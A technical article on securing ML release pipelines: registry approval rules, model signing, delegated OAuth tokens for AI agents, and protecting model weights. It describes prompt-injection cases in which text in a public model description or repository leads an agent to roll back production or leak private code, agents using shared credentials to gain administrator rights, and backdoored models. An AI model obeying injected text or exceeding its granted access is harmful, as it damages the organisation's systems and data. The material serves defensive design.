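Unity Catalog is where Databricks customers manage data and models. It includes a hosted MLflow registry, according to Databricks' *Registered Models*. A team promotes a model version by giving it an alias, a name such as "champion" that points to one version number. Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog* recommends aliases for showing which version is in use, which a catalogue name such as "prod" doesn't show.

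A training job can upload a model version to Unity Catalog without being able to promote it. Uploading requires only the CREATE MODEL VERSION privilege. According to Databricks' *Model Alias*, only the model's owner or an administrator of the metastore (Unity Catalog's top-level container) can set an alias to promote a version.

The deployment job is harder to restrict. Databricks lists no model privilege for setting an alias alone, so an identity that promotes models has to be an owner or a metastore administrator. An owner can also upload versions, delete them and change permissions. Deleting a version also deletes its aliases, according to Databricks' *Uc Registered Models*, so an intruder in the deployment job could delete both the production model and the alias that servers use to find it.

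Databricks' *MLflow 3 deployment jobs* describes an approval feature, which the company still calls experimental. Each new model version starts a job that tests it, waits for approval and then deploys it. The approval step fails until somebody sets a tag on the version to "Approved". If the tag is governed, the administrator can limit who may set it, for instance to keep the model's owner from approving or to require separate approvals from the legal and security teams.

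The approval binds only people who use the job, because an owner can set the alias directly or disconnect the job from the model. The job also runs with the owner's credentials by default, and Databricks warns that anyone who may upload a version can therefore run arbitrary code in the job. A training job that is only allowed to upload versions could thus use the owner's right to promote them. Databricks recommends running the job under a service identity with minimal permissions. That helps, but if the same identity tests and deploys, code hidden in the new version could still deploy it before anyone approves it.

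Some model registries have a built-in way to request another person's approval. According to Databricks, its older registry had one for moving a model version to a new stage. In Comet, a competing product, ordinary members ask the owners of their workspace. In Unity Catalog, Databricks' newer registry, a company that wants to separate these duties for each release has to program the separation into the approval step.

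| Rule | SageMaker | Unity Catalog |
|---|---|---|
| An uploader cannot approve | Yes, with conditions on stage and status | Yes, with a governed tag, if the job does not run as the owner |
| An approver cannot upload | Yes, by withholding the right to create versions | Yes, if the approver does not own the model |
| Whoever promotes cannot upload | Yes, with a separate deployment role | No, because promotion requires ownership or metastore administration |
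| Nobody approves their own upload | Only with a check outside the registry | Only with the company's own code |
| No administrator can override these rules | No | No |

Even perfect approval rules would not have stopped Hawkins from overwriting a registered SageMaker model in storage. To stop that attack, the server needs a way to detect that the file has changed.

### What a model signature covers

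The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a standard format for model signatures, called OMS. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain, one signature covers all the files of a model:

1. The signer computes a hash of each file, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer.
2. The signer lists the files and their hashes in a manifest and signs it with a private key. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model itself stays unchanged.
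3. The server checks the signature, recomputes the hashes from the files it has received and compares them with the manifest.

Signing each file separately would be weaker than signing the whole release, because an attacker could combine the weights of version 12 with the tokenizer of version 9 and every file would still have a valid signature. Signing only the weights is worse. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) presents an attack that works through unsigned templates and metadata, and reports that signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack.

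*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. It also describes a second signature at publication as valuable. The training job can add the first signature to record where the files came from. The signing service adds the second to record that the company approved them, and model servers should require that second signature.

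The signer can use a stored private key or Sigstore, a service that records signatures in a public log. Sigstore gives the signer a short-lived certificate for an identity it already has, such as a GitHub job's, so there is no permanent key to steal. But the server must then check that the signature came from the expected identity, which the verification command in securesign's *Model Transparency*, a version of the OpenSSF signing tool, takes as an input. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to check for one particular IBM address.

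CoSAI advises checking the signature after download and, ideally, again just before loading the model into memory. Many servers don't check at all. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025, but Kliukovkin (2026) reports in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that checking signatures on the serving side is still manual. Kubernetes can verify a container image before it starts the program inside, but this check doesn't cover most models, because the program's pod downloads them from storage afterwards.

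Kliukovkin has proposed adding the check to the download step of KServe, a widely used platform for serving models. In his measurements, hashing a model while it downloaded added less than 0.1% to delivery time, but hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. Another program in the same pod could still alter the files after the check, and a server that restarts within the pod would load them without a new check.

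### A signer that signs on request

If the signing service signs any manifest that the training job sends it, an intruder in the training job can alter the model, send the new hashes and receive a valid signature. Every server will then accept the altered file, even though the signature proves only that the file passed through the compromised training job.

The attack on the software company SolarWinds followed this pattern. SLSA, a specification for securing the steps by which software reaches its users, describes an implant in the build platform that altered the software during each build. The company's normal release process then signed the altered software, so the attackers didn't need to steal the signing key. CoSAI, however, cites the attack as a case of a leaked key.

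The signing service should therefore ignore any hashes that the caller supplies and look for evidence that the caller couldn't have written. Before it signs version 12, it should confirm that:

- the evaluation job recorded test results for these exact hashes
- somebody on the list of approvers approved the same hashes
- that person neither started the training run nor changed its code
- the files now in storage still have those hashes.

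The open standard in-toto can supply such evidence. Each step signs a record of what it did, so a verifier can check that the expected steps produced the file, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains. The training job must not be able to write the other steps' records, or change the service's code or list of approvers.

With Sigstore, a training job on GitHub may be able to sign a model without the signing service. If its workflow is allowed to request an identity statement, the job can produce a valid signature under its own identity. Only the servers' rule for accepting signatures then keeps that model out of production. The rule must specify the signing service's exact identity, because a rule that accepts any of the company's jobs would also accept the training job.

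### What a signature does not prove

A signature shows who signed a set of files and that the files have not changed since. CoSAI says a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Sharif adds in a draft internet standard that signing the model files does not cover where the training data came from. If someone poisoned that data, the company will have trained, approved and signed a poisoned model.

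The signature also does not show that a version is current. Version 9 still has a valid signature after the team finds a weakness in it, so an attacker who can write to storage could put the old files where servers look for version 12. To prevent this, Kliukovkin proposes writing the expected hash into the server's configuration and having the server refuse any other file.

The signature on the original weights doesn't cover versions derived from them. Many people run quantized models, which have lower-precision weights so that they fit on smaller machines. Third parties often make these models. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 popular repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about how its files were made for an outsider to reproduce them exactly. A third party can sign its own file, but a dishonest one can also sign a file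 that contains a backdoor.

In a trial on four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit after supplying two missing settings. A company can avoid the problem by quantizing its models itself, recording the settings and treating the result as a new version that needs its own tests, approval and signature.

### How much a second identity helps

The benefit of a second identity depends mostly on whether one event can compromise both. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that in a given year an attacker has a 2% chance of compromising the uploader's identity and an independent 2% chance of compromising the approver's. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance of one event that compromises both, such as the theft of a key that can issue tokens for anyone.

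If one identity can release a model alone, the release is safe only if that identity escapes both dangers, so the chance of failure is:

1 − (0.98 × 0.995) = 2.49%

If a release needs two identities, it fails if the common cause occurs or, when it doesn't, if the attacker compromises each identity separately:

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.02² = 0.54%

| Assumption | One identity | Two identities |
|---|---|---|
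| No common cause | 2% | 0.04% |
| Common cause of 0.5% | 2.49% | 0.54% |
| The same, with each identity's own risk halved to 1% | 1.50% | 0.51% |
| Common cause halved to 0.25%, own risks still 2% | 2.25% | 0.29% |

The second identity reduces the chance of failure by a factor of 50 if there is no common cause, but by a factor of less than five if there is one. The common cause then accounts for about 93% of the remaining risk, so adding a third identity would only reduce the total from 0.54% to 0.50%. The company would gain much more by making sure that the uploader and the approver do not depend on the same laptop, administrator or cloud project.

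The number of people in each role also matters. Suppose ten engineers may all upload versions and approve each other's. Any two compromised accounts are then enough to upload and approve a malicious version. If accounts are compromised independently, the chance of this is about 1.6%. If eight of the engineers may only upload and the other two may only approve, it falls to about 0.6%. Per-release separation is more convenient, but in a larger team it gives an attacker many more pairs of accounts to choose from.

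### How the division fails

An administrator who can change permissions can take on both the uploader and approver roles, release a model and then restore the old settings. Requiring a second administrator for such changes makes this harder, as does immediately alerting someone outside the administrators' group. Governed tags in Databricks need the same safeguards. Microsoft, which sells Databricks on its cloud, says account administrators can create and manage the policies behind these tags by default.

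Putting the signing service under a different administrator from the registry also helps, because a registry administrator who has approved his own model would still lack the signature that servers check for. SLSA warns that access settings are "almost impossible to get right and keep right", and advises requiring signed evidence of how each file was produced.

Approval without inspection is probably the most common failure, because it saves everyone time. If the approver accepts whatever arrives, a compromised uploader alone can release an altered model, and the 0.54% in the example rises back to 2.49%. An approver who catches half of the altered models lowers that to about 1.5%.

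Models are harder to inspect than ordinary code. SLSA describes a contractor for SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, who added code that redirected funds to himself, and suggests that a second reviewer could have caught it. Nobody can read weights the way they read code, and a backdoored model may pass every test that doesn't contain its trigger. An approver can still check that the version came from reviewed code and known data, that the tested files have the same hashes as the files being approved, and that no unexpected files were added.

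People who have to approve 40 models every night will soon stop looking at them. For models that a team retrains often, it may be more honest to use an automatic rule, provided the people who train the model can't change the tests or the passing score. Approvers' time is better spent on new code, new data and unusual results.

People usually grant emergency access for a good reason, but it can outlast the emergency. For example, if a model fails at night while the approver is asleep, someone may give the on-call engineer every permission. If nobody withdraws those permissions after the fault is fixed, an attacker who steals that one account can release a model.

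Most emergencies don't need such broad access. An on-call engineer can use the deployment job to restore an older version that is still approved and signed, which requires no new approval. For the rare emergency that needs a new version immediately, the company can set up an emergency role that expires automatically after, say, four hours, alerts a colleague whenever someone uses it, and triggers a review the next day. The expiry matters most because it ends the access even if everyone forgets to revoke it.

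One person may also control two accounts, such as her own and a service's or an agent's, so the signing service should compare the accounts' owners, as listed in the inventory, as well as the accounts themselves. This won't detect an engineer who borrows a colleague's login, but giving each person a hardware key to keep makes borrowing more awkward.

### Teams of two or three

A small team can fill all seven roles in the table because only the approver and the administrator are people. The other five are programs, and a team of two can give each one its own account as easily as a team of fifty can. A thief who takes over a model server or a training job then faces the same obstacles whatever the team's size.

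Two people can also review each other's releases. Both may train and approve models, but neither may approve a version they worked on. This requires separating duties per release, because fixed roles would leave one person always training and the other always approving. A short program can compare the approver's name with the names of those who worked on the version, and the signing service is a sensible place to run it.

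The administrator's account is harder to restrict, because one of the two people will normally hold it and could use it to bypass the rule. They can keep it out of daily use and split the login, so that one knows the password and the other keeps the hardware key. A team of three can give the third person the administrator's account and the alerts, and leave training and approval to the other two.

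A person who works alone can't separate duties and should not claim to. They can still make a stolen token less useful by letting the training job upload models but not sign them, and by using a hardware key on a different device to approve each version. This protects the model from a thief who has only the token or only the key, but not from the person's own mistakes.

With two people, the main drawback is delay when one is away. The other can still restart servers and roll back to a signed version, but can't deploy a new version until the absent person has looked at the test results, which may mean a few minutes' work on holiday.

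## Giving AI agents their own identities and limited authority

A training job needs the same permissions every night, but an AI agent may compare two models for one engineer in the morning and upload a version for another in the afternoon. A company can let the agent log in with each engineer's token, give all its agents one service account, or use delegation. With delegation, each agent has its own identity and acts for a person using a token that names both the agent and the person. Delegation takes the most work to set up, but it is the only option that can limit the agent to its current task and record who requested that task.

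### Three ways to give an agent access

Suppose the company with eight teams and 40 models gives an engineer on the fraud team write access to her team's five models. She asks an agent to upload a new version of the fraud detector.

| Arrangement | What the log records | What a stolen token reaches | What a misled agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's own token | The engineer, whether she or the agent acted | Everything she may do, including writing to five models | The same |
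| One service account for the agents of all eight teams | The account, but neither the person nor the agent | Writing to all 40 models | The same, even when it works for someone who may write to none |
| The agent's own identity, with delegation | The engineer and the agent | Uploading to one model until the token expires | Upload a bad version of that model |

Many people start by giving an agent their own token because this needs no administrator. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) counts the tools this can expose on GitHub. If a user connects a coding agent with a classic token that covers her repositories, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository she can access. Summarising the open issues of one repository needs only two of those tools, both read-only.

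Attackers can exploit permissions that an agent doesn't need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a case that Invariant Labs published in May 2025, in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A token that could read only the public repository would have prevented this. Agents can also disrupt services. By OpenAI's own account, agents in 2026 used a shared credential to gain administrator rights, and eight days later the company's package store failed under their traffic.

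A shared service account makes the log even less useful, and such gaps seem common. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

A platform can give each agent its own identity without anyone creating accounts by hand. In *Agyn*, Benkovich and Valkov (2026) describe their company's platform for running agents, which starts a separate copy of an agent for each user and task. Each copy receives a certificate when it starts, and the platform passes that identity on to every service the agent calls. After a copy has been idle for five minutes, the platform stops it and deletes its identity. The paper reports no measurements, so it shows that the design is possible but not how well it resists attack.

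### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the main danger of a shared, powerful account in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example was a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler could write to the directory where it kept its usage statistics, which also held the computer's billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records.

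The compiler was a deputy with two kinds of authority, its own for the statistics and the user's for the output. It could not specify to the operating system which one to use for a particular file.

An agent that may promote models can fail in the same way. Suppose the fraud team runs version 12 of its detector and wants to compare it with a public model:

1. An engineer asks the agent to make the comparison.
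2. The agent reads the public model's description. Its author has written there that any comparison must begin by returning production to the previous version.
3. The agent follows this instruction and asks the registry to promote version 11.
4. The registry checks whether the agent may promote models, finds that it may, and makes the change.

Whoever wrote the description has no account at the company. The servers will accept version 11's old signature, so if that version has a weakness criminals know about, they can exploit it again. An engineer at the company who is only allowed to read models could also misuse the agent by asking it to promote one, because the registry would check only the agent's permission.

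Developers can train a model to give a user's instructions priority over text in a document. According to Surapani and colleagues, this reduces how often agents obey injected instructions, but it can't guarantee that they never will, so a program outside the model has to check each action.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that Saltzer and Schroeder also describe. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of its name, so the compiler could write only to a file the user had the right to change. The equivalent for an agent is a token that carries the authority for one request. If the engineer's request for a comparison produces a read-only token, the promotion fails whatever the description contains.

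Surapani and colleagues also recommend that an agent lose its write access once it has read untrusted content in the same session, unless someone authorises the write again. In a registry, the simplest precaution is to leave promotion to a job that runs fixed code, as in the release permission table. The agent can then recommend a version but not promote it.

### Token exchange, step by step

OAuth is the standard that many online services use to let a program act for a user without her password. One of its extensions, RFC 8693 from 2020, defines token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another. The authorization server, the company's service for issuing tokens, handles the exchange:

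1. The engineer logs in and gives the agent its task. The software that runs the agent now holds a token that identifies her.
2. The agent obtains a token that identifies itself, for example through workload identity federation.
3. The software sends both tokens to the authorization server, with the name of the registry and the permissions it wants.
4. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this engineer. The engineer's token can include a field called `may_act`, which names who may act for her.
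5. The server issues a new token that names both of them and has its own permissions and expiry time.
6. The agent presents the new token to the registry. The registry checks that the token permits the action and records both names.

| Field | Where it appears | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| `subject_token` | Request | The token that identifies the engineer |
| `actor_token` | Request | The token that identifies the agent |
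| `audience` | Request | The model registry |
| `scope` | Request and new token | Upload versions of the fraud detector |
| `sub` | New token | The engineer |
| `act` | New token | The agent, in a `sub` field of its own |
| `exp` | New token | The time when the token expires |

This is delegation because the token's `act` field names the agent. RFC 8693 also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the engineer and the registry can't tell the agent from her. The actor token is optional in the request, so a developer who leaves it out may get a working token and never notice that the log doesn't name the agent. An administrator should make the authorization server refuse requests from agents that don't include an actor token.

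With both names in the token, the signing service can also enforce separation of duties. If the engineer uploaded version 12 and her agent tries to approve it, the `sub` field shows that the approval comes from her.

Token exchange does not require the engineer to agree at the time. *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, would have added this step. A field called `requested_actor` would name the agent when the service asked the user for consent. According to WorkOS, which sells login software, the authorization server would then check that the agent collecting the token was the one the user had agreed to. The draft has expired, but a company that runs its own authorization server can copy the idea.

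A registry that can't read an `act` field needs a gateway in front of it. The gateway checks the delegated token, records the names of both the agent and whoever it is acting for, and makes the request with its own registry credential. That credential has to cover everything any agent may do, so it needs as much protection as an administrator's. If the gateway skips a check, it can become a confused deputy.

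A thief who steals only the agent's credential can't use this exchange, because the server also requires a token that identifies a person. An intruder who breaks into the software that runs the agents may find both the agent's credential and the token of every engineer whose task is in progress. That software should therefore discard each person's token as soon as the task ends.

### The intersection rule

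RFC 8693 leaves it to the authorization server to decide which permissions the new token should have. A sound rule is to grant only what three separate limits all allow:

effective permission = person's rights ∩ agent's ceiling ∩ task's scope

The agent's ceiling is the most an administrator will let this agent do for anyone. The symbol ∩ means "what both sets contain". In the example, the engineer may write to five models, the ceiling includes two of them, and her task covers one of those two.

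| Model | Engineer may write | Within the agent's ceiling | Named in the task | Agent may write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detector | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refund checker | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Identity checker | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dispute sorter | Yes | No | No | No |
| Merchant scorer | Yes | No | No | No |

One model remains after all three limits are applied, and each limit prevents a different failure. The person's rights prevent a junior employee from using the agent to reach models she can't reach herself. The ceiling on the agent's access protects the most sensitive models when a senior engineer with wide access gives the agent a task. The task's scope restricts what an injected instruction can make the agent do when the other two limits would allow more.

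The rule doesn't protect the one model the agent can still update. If the engineer asks the agent to upload a new fraud detector and a malicious document leads it to upload an altered file instead, all three limits permit the upload, so the separate approval and signature have to block that file.

The server must intersect permissions as pairs of an action and a model, because treating actions and models separately can create permissions that nobody granted. Suppose an engineer may upload the fraud detector and delete old versions of the refund checker. A token listing the actions "upload, delete" and the models "fraud detector, refund checker" would also let her agent delete the fraud detector.

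The rule can also fail if the registry adds permissions from another source. For example, if an administrator has given the agent's own account standing write access to 40 models, an agent blocked under its delegated token can log in with that account instead. The agent's account should therefore have no registry permissions except those it receives for a task. If the intersection is empty, the server should refuse the request rather than fall back on the agent's ceiling to keep work moving.

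### Sub-agents

Agents often pass parts of a task to other agents. A sub-agent should get no more than its parent has for the task, narrowed again by the sub-agent's own ceiling and the subtask:

sub-agent's permission = parent's effective permission ∩ sub-agent's ceiling ∩ subtask's scope

If a parent agent that may read and upload a fraud-detection model asks a sub-agent to summarise the model's test results, the sub-agent gets permission to read those results. It can't upload a model, even if its maximum permissions would allow uploads when it works for another parent. Its token should expire no later than the parent's.

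Token exchange can record the chain by nesting one `act` field inside another, with the current agent on the outside. Under RFC 8693, the earlier agents are information only, and services must ignore them when deciding on access. The chain therefore helps an investigator but doesn't limit what the sub-agent can do, so the authorization server has to put the narrower permissions into the new token's scope. Surapani and colleagues found nothing in OAuth itself that guarantees this narrowing at each step.

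Macaroons and Biscuits, two token formats that the survey covers, let a holder add restrictions but not remove any, so a token passed to a subagent can't grant more access than the parent's own. A parent agent could add "read only" and "expires in ten minutes" to its token and pass it on without contacting the authorization server. But the registry has to be able to interpret the restrictions, and most registries would need a gateway for this.

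Narrowing each sub-agent's permissions doesn't limit what several can do together. If ten sub-agents may each download one model, together they can copy ten. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism in the work they reviewed that limits the combined use of permitted reads to what the original task needs. Parkinson and colleagues propose that sub-agents share their parent's allowance, so that an agent can't increase its allowance by starting more sub-agents. A registry can apply the same idea more simply by counting downloads per task instead of per agent.

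### Standards for agent identity

A company can build all of this on published standards, but it has to decide how to combine them. RFC 8693 and RFC 9396 are both finished. RFC 9396 lets a program describe the access it wants in structured detail, such as one action on one model. According to Surapani and colleagues, there is no agreed vocabulary for translating a person's request into those details.

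The documents written specifically for agents are at an earlier stage. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) sets out how an agent should identify itself and obtain authority. IETF (2026) describes the March version as applying existing standards instead of defining new protocols. In August, Surapani and colleagues listed the draft as a proposal that no working group had adopted, but by 9 September the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted it and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means that the group will develop the text, which may still change a good deal.

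In the United States, Booth and colleagues use the NIST concept paper to ask for advice on whether a project should demonstrate existing identity standards on agents. NIST (2026) took comments until 2 April, including on how to audit agents and limit the harm from prompt injection. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the Identiverse conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which also mentions a planned demonstration project. Auditors therefore have no NIST standard for agent identity yet and have to rely on general controls such as AC-6.

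The 2026 Singapore Consensus, prepared by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts least privilege and traceable identity first among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It also lists identifying and authenticating agents as a research priority, so that people can trace what agents did. It warns that the evidence for its principles varies and that work on multi-agent systems is still at an early stage.

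### Scoping a task from its description

The intersection rule depends on somebody knowing the task's scope before the agent starts. A fair objection is that people use agents for tasks whose steps they can't foresee. For example, an engineer who asks an agent why a model has become worse doesn't know which versions or datasets the agent will need to read.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether a program could use a request's wording to predict which permissions it needed. He used 600 invented tasks from six departments of an invented company, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needed. He trained a small language model on 500 of them and tested it on the other 100. The system granted a permission only if the department's ceiling allowed it and the model predicted that the task needed it.

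Noyan weighted each permission 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, so an agent with all 15 permissions scored 31. He then measured how much each limit reduced that score.

| Permissions granted | Average score left | Share removed | Tasks denied a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 31 | None | None |
| Those within the department's ceiling | 22.35 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Those within the ceiling and the predicted scope | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |

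Limiting agents by task removed about three times as much access as limiting them by department. Comparing the system with an agent that has every permission overstates the system's benefit, since many companies already limit access by role. The prediction removed 78.3% of the access that remained under the ceiling alone. All these figures also count permissions the system wrongly removed, so a system that refused everything would score 100%.

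Every task in the test was legitimate, so the results provide little evidence about attacks. Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who can influence a task's description could make the model grant too much access. He also drew the training and test tasks from the same six departments, so the accuracy may not carry over to a different company.

Noyan tested a third layer, a set of rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and sending data to outside addresses. The rules added nothing while the prediction worked. Without the prediction, they reduced the ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Most of the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions, so Noyan suggests applying the rules when the agent tries to use the second permission.

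An agent's authority is easier to limit in a registry than across a whole company, because a registry has few kinds of action and a person can usually name the model she wants to change, even if she can't list everything the agent will need to read. The company could ask her to choose the model and the action from a list when she assigns the task. The agent could then read that model's versions and test results freely, but would have to ask before reading other models or changing anything.

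### Wrongful refusals

Noyan's figures also show that, with narrow permissions, an engineer who gives an agent 20 tasks a day would see four or five stop for lack of a permission. Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for practical use: fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and the precision score (roughly, the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed) had to be at least 0.90. None of the settings he tried met both.

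Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model given six examples, denied a needed permission on 11% of tasks, less often than the small model. But it left about twice as much unneeded authority in place, weighted by risk, as the small model did at its recommended setting.

Finer permissions may help more than a better model. A single permission, to read databases, accounted for 34% of the unneeded authority that remained, because it covered harmless and sensitive data alike. Permission to read the whole registry has the same defect. When Noyan simulated replacing the prediction for one other permission, sending email outside the company, with a fixed list, wrongful refusals fell from 21% to 18%. (These figures are for the prediction without the department ceiling.)

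A company can measure how often narrow permissions would refuse requests before it enforces them. For a few weeks, the authorization server calculates the narrow permissions and records which requests it would have refused, while agents keep working within their maximum permissions. The administrator can then correct the scopes that fail most often. Read access is the best permission to grant generously, but only for models whose theft would do little harm. Wrongly refusing to promote a model delays someone by a few minutes, which seems acceptable.

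### Extra authority for a limited time

Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent start with very little and borrow more as it works. Its owner sets the most it may borrow, and each extra permission expires automatically. The agent pays for what it holds from a budget that refills over time, and it can see the price before it chooses an action. Apart from a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost per minute is:

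cost = s × (sum of the weights of the extra permissions held)

Reading one repository has a weight of 1, writing to it 3 and administering it 9. The multiplier s rises as the agent approaches a combination that the company has forbidden, which in this example is untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. When the agent has one of the three, s is 1.5, and when it has two, s is 3. The system always refuses the third.

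Suppose an agent has read untrusted public comments and needs to repair the code in a public repository. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to a public repository adds a second part of the forbidden combination, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. Over 20 minutes in the simulation, an agent that reads first, takes write permission for six minutes and then returns it uses 93 units, compared with 240 for an agent that holds both permissions throughout.

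In one simulation, an injected instruction took over an agent. The agent borrowed access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each before its budget ran out. The ban on the forbidden combination stopped it from publishing them, while the budget only limited how much it could read. A company could therefore adopt the ban without building the whole pricing system.

In a model registry, the ban could stop an agent from promoting anything in a session where it has read both an outsider's model description and one of the company's private models. The ban has to continue after the agent gives up its read permission, because the text stays in its working memory. This will block some legitimate work, such as comparing a public model with a private one and then promoting the better one. A person or a fresh session that receives only the test scores can do the promotion instead.

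The proposal is still untested. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers in the simulation to make the rules visible, and they don't yet know whether agents would respond to the prices. Agents do not reliably choose the narrower tool unprompted. In another study that Parkinson and colleagues cite, six of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. The protection also works only if every route to the registry passes through the service that lends permissions, so one password accidentally left in the agent's environment would defeat it.

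The Model Context Protocol, a widely used specification for connecting agents to tools, already includes a simpler form of borrowing, in which an agent starts with a narrow token and can request a wider one when a tool refuses the first. According to Surapani and colleagues, this procedure covers only the connection to the tool's server, so it doesn't limit what happens when one agent passes work to another.

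### Approval by habit

If a person has to decide every time an agent asks for more authority, that person may soon approve everything. Parkinson and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic, whose users approved 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the requests were probably reasonable and a careful user would have approved them too. A better measure would be how often people approve malicious requests, which Parkinson and colleagues propose to study. Still, if people approved 93% of requests without looking at them, their approval would stop only 7% of the malicious ones.

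Asking less often is the obvious remedy. Surapani and colleagues suggest matching the check to the risk, which in a registry could work like this:

| Request | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Read a model's description or test results | The authorization server, with a record in the log |
| Upload a version of a model named in the task | The authorization server, under the intersection rule |
| Read the weights of a model outside the task | The person who gave the task, if her own rights allow it |
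| Delete a version or request its promotion | A person who did not give the task |
| Change permissions | Nobody, because no agent may do this |

The last row matters because an outright refusal works even when nobody is paying attention. Grouping requests also helps. In the simulated attack, the owner received one request for 22 private repositories during a task to summarise public comments, which would look suspicious to almost anyone. The owner might not have been suspicious of 22 separate requests for one repository each.

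The wording of an approval request should come from the authorization server, since an injected instruction can control the agent's own explanation. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the exact action, the data involved and the sources that influenced the request, and letting the user accept, narrow or refuse it. A request that reads "The agent wants to restore version 11 of the fraud detector after reading a public model's description" gives an engineer a reason to stop that "Allow this action?" does not.

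## Restricting who can read or copy the most sensitive weights

Release checks don't stop anyone from copying a model. An attacker has to get past an approver, a signing service and a deployment job to put an altered fraud detector into production, but can steal the detector with one successful read by any identity that has permission to open the file. The company can't recall a stolen copy the way it can roll back a bad release. It also can't block all access to the file, because model servers load the weights every time they start and researchers work with them every day.

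Each additional reader makes the weights less safe because an attacker needs to compromise only one, whereas a release that requires two identities forces the attacker to compromise both. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising any given reader in a year, independently of the others. The chance of compromising at least one is 18% with 20 readers, about 40% with 50 and 63% with 100.

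Strict limits on who can read model weights make sense only for weights that would be costly to lose. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Someone who stole the weights would avoid the training cost and pay only to run the model.

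### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system should withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of which account opened the weights; no shared accounts |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; hardware keys for login |
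| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies; restricted ways to use them; several approvers for each full copy |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; encryption while the model runs |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND's Security Level 2 (SL2) does not cover insider threats, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company that claims to meet SL2 is therefore not claiming protection against its own employees. RAND considered SL5, the highest level, impossible to achieve in 2024.

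The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND therefore offers the measures as rough benchmarks rather than a standard.

multipliercg reports in *Securing AI from exfiltration* that the SL5 Task Force has been building prototypes and working to turn SL5 into a standard that AI companies could adopt.

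### Fewer copies, and keys held elsewhere

An attacker who finds a forgotten, unprotected copy of the weights can steal it without getting past the protections on the others. At SL3, RAND recommends keeping weights in a small number of centrally managed places, such as one each for training, research and production, and preventing researchers from making copies elsewhere. The machines that store the weights should not also run less secure programs.

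Encryption helps most when different identities control the file and its key. A storage administrator can then copy the encrypted file but can't use it. When a model server starts, it fetches the file and proves its identity to a separate key service, which lets it decrypt the file. If one identity can both fetch the file and use the key, a thief who takes over that identity can decrypt the weights. Cloud storage often decrypts files automatically for any account with permission to read them, so an administrator should check who can use the key before relying on encryption.

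The server still has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder there could copy them from memory. Confidential computing, which RAND recommends at SL4, is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the memory so that even the machine's administrator can't read it, and the key service releases the key only after the processor has proved which code it is running. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it not ready for production.

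### Using a model without reading its file

Most people who work with a model need its results but not the file itself. RAND's SL3 therefore bars even authorised users from reading the weights directly on ordinary systems, and suggests three alternatives.

One arrangement gives users an interface that returns results but never the weights. Customers send text and receive text. Researchers who want to adjust the model can also use two functions. The first runs an input through the model and returns the output of its last layer. The second takes the corrections for that layer and propagates them back through the model.

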